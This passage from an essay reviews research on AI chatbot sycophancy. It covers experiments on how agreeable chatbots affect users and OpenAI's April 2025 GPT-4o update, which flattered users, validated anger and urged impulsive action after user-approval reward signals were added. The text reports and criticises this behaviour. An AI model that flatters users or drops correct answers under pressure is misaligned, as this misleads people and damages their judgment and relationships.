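Giving in lowers the adviser's accuracy by only five points, but it triples how many of the person's mistakes the adviser confirms. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence. The shared answer is right 90% of the time when the independent adviser agrees with the person, but 78% of the time when the other adviser does, which is not much better than the person's own 70%. The one benefit is that the adviser who gives in disputes fewer right answers. A test that left out the person's opinion would miss the problem, because both advisers would score 80%.

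The same thing can happen with personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average. In an example reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

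### Does agreement change what people do?

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half had a sycophantic chatbot that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. Afterwards, these participants felt about 25% more "in the right" than those with a non-sycophantic chatbot, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

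The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in a written scenario. In one such experiment, sycophantic replies made them feel 62% more in the right and 28% less willing to make amends. Whether the reply was warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike made no significant difference to either result. In another experiment, whether people thought the reply came from a person or an AI made no significant difference either. The content of the replies mattered much more than how human they seemed, so labeling the adviser as an AI or giving it a cooler tone is unlikely to solve the problem on its own.

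In the written scenarios, however, the non-sycophantic reply told people they were in the wrong, so some of the difference may have come from criticism lowering people's confidence rather than flattery raising it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, instead compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with one or the other. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no less willing to consider that person's perspective. This is a reason not to attribute the whole effect to flattery, though it isn't a failed replication, because Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes.

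In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made the missing comparison between people who consulted a sycophantic AI and people who consulted none. In March 2026, 1,510 US adults each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or invest in stocks. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without AI or after about three minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

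The ordinary chatbot tended to raise considerations that favoured the participant's leaning (62% of them did). Yet the choices of people leaning in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without AI. They would have been further apart if agreement pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, and 82% of the 249 researchers asked to predict the result had expected this. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not drive them further apart than having no AI.

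Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to people still learning something from the other 38% and allowing for the bias. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people slightly more accurate. These results are strong evidence that a sycophantic adviser isn't always worse than none, but they are weaker evidence about advice on a quarrel with a friend. Someone deciding how to divide a few dollars has little pride at stake and can learn useful facts from a chatbot, while someone asking whether they treated a friend badly is mainly asking to be judged.

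The effects may also build up over time. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people either to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks, or to have no such conversations. People with the sycophantic version reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people. The researchers suggest that people found their friends less satisfying once the AI felt nearly as understanding as their friends.

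That difference is small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not a main one. Other evidence on longer use is hard to interpret. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned type of chatbot made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but loneliness may have led them to use it more.

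### Do people want to be agreed with?

If people prefer sycophantic answers, companies that aim to please their users will tend to build chatbots that give them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbot versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose it because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to, not because its advice was more useful.

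But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps explain the disagreement. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini different *system prompts*, which are instructions that a company adds before the user's first message. One version was told to put accuracy above agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while an ordinary version had no such instructions. They first tested how often each version gave a true answer while a simulated user kept arguing for a different one. The accurate version scored 81.9%, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

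Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. But they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, which was already fairly sycophantic. Which version people used also made no significant difference to the quality of their final emails or to how often they changed their opinions.

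People may therefore dislike an AI that is less agreeable than usual without wanting a more agreeable one. Personal advice could be an exception, since feeling understood is part of what people want from it. Naveed and Fain's title slightly overstates the result, because the people in their study never saw the accuracy test. They may have disliked the accurate version's manner, in which case a more tactful version could be just as accurate and more popular.

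### How user feedback helped to spoil an update

Microsoft's guidelines advise designers to learn from users' behaviour and to encourage feedback. This is nearly always sound advice for a music service, because listeners know best whether they like a song, and their ratings mainly affect their own recommendations. But a chatbot user who gives a thumbs up to an answer about a drug is not an authority on whether it is true, and if the company trains its model on these ratings, they change everyone else's answers too.

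In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the model answers many prompts, and several *reward signals* score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

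An invented example shows how a useful signal can do harm when it counts for too much. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the existing signals and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever approval counts for more than a third of the total.

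OpenAI believes that something like this happened. It said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights, so the thumbs data probably contributed but has not been shown to be the only cause. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse.

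The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and finished releasing the update on 25 April. It changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

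One can reply that the guideline was sound and that OpenAI misused the feedback. The company largely accepts this, writing that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Microsoft's guideline recommends collecting feedback, not training a model to maximise approval. OpenAI could have had people review the answers that got a thumbs-down to find out what went wrong, which would not have rewarded flattery.

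The reply is mostly right, but the guideline to encourage feedback doesn't specify when approval is the goal and when it is only a rough sign of quality. The distinction matters less for song recommendations, where approval and quality are nearly the same, but approval is a poor measure of a chatbot's answer whenever the truth is unwelcome.

### Would better feedback have caught it?

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also gives very little information. In October 2026, Frik, Bernd and colleagues proposed a more detailed form of feedback in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. The team, which included researchers at the online marketplace eBay, inspected 40 products with generative features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on them. Many others used a slightly modified general bug-report form that left out problems such as bias or offensive content. The researchers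 then asked 24 eBay staff to evaluate 12 of the feedback tools, and tested a prototype with 13 eBay users.

Users found the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons quick and familiar, but disagreed about what the buttons rated. Even when a screen showed a single generated item, some thought the buttons referred to that item and others to the whole feature. People who had to report something serious, such as harmful content, often looked for another way to report it because they saw the buttons as a simple vote. The prototype therefore kept the buttons and added a short list of common problems and a comment box. Most participants liked the list, and several thought the company would be more likely to act on feedback that combined a category with details.

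This form would give a company much better information about faults that users notice. It probably would not have caught the faults in GPT-4o, because a person who enjoys unearned praise sees no fault to report. Frik and colleagues also tested only whether people could use the form, not whether their answers would improve a model.

OpenAI proposed a different remedy in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues casts doubt on this remedy, because satisfaction measured after three weeks would still have favoured the sycophantic AI. Its users kept rating their conversations as more helpful than the other groups did, and felt increasingly understood as the weeks went by.

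A company could instead ask people later what they did with the advice and how it turned out, though many would not reply. It could also test the model by asking the same question while stating different opinions and checking whether the answer changes. OpenAI's plan to add sycophancy tests to its release process is closer to this second approach, and doesn't depend on users recognising the problem.

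### When a familiar model changes

Microsoft's guidelines also advise designers to change a system's behaviour cautiously. For predictive AI, the main reason was that people learn where a system fails, and after an update it may fail in cases they no longer check. An update to a chatbot can also change its manner. By the time of the rollback, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year without changing the model's name.

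OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that the company had still not explained how the model differed from day to day. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle changes and describe their known limitations.

People can object even to changes that the company announces. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a model they knew and found warmer. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Users are unlikely to protest in this way when a mail filter gets a new classifier.

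Such complaints deserve attention but are hard to interpret. Some people may have lost a way of working that suited them, including prompts they had refined over months. Others may have missed being agreed with. A company can't tell from the complaints alone how much of what users miss was good for them. Keeping the old model available respects people's choice but also preserves the model's faults. Offering a choice of personalities, as OpenAI planned to do after the rollback, has the same problem, since most people in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues chose the sycophantic version when they had alternatives.

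The advice to change cautiously therefore still makes sense for releasing a new model, but less so for withdrawing a harmful one. In April 2025, a gradual release, with time to study the model's effects, might have exposed fewer people to the flattery, while a gradual rollback would have exposed more. In both cases, people would have benefited from knowing what was changing and why.

### Rules that depend on training

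Designers of older systems could write many rules of good behaviour directly into the software. Horvitz's calendar assistant, for example, was programmed to ask the user a question when its estimate fell between two thresholds. With a chatbot, the company has to train the model in when to ask, how firmly to disagree, and whether to begin an answer with "I'm not sure". OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does so in Claude's constitution. Both documents describe how the system should treat the person using it, which used to be part of an interface designer's job.

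Users and researchers can read a published rule, argue with it and compare the model's behaviour with it. But publishing a rule doesn't make the model follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o, because the reward signals used in training favoured other behaviour.

A rule is therefore only as dependable as the training behind it, which may work in some situations and not others. For example, a model might learn to criticise a bad poem honestly but still tell a user what they want to hear about a divorce.

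Training may carry over better if the model is also taught the document that describes how it should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), researchers at Anthropic trained models to understand such a document, and the models then generalised better from later alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends. However, a model that understands a rule against flattery may still learn to flatter if later reward signals favour it, as they did with GPT-4o.

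Even a well-trained model can behave differently once another company builds a product on it. Naveed and Fain tested versions that all ran on the same model, and changing the instructions in the system prompt was enough to move its accuracy under pressure from 59.6% up to 81.9% or down to 8.7%. Users normally can't see these instructions. Researchers who want to know how a chatbot will treat someone who is wrong therefore have to test the finished product, in long conversations as well as single questions, and test it again when the model or its instructions change.
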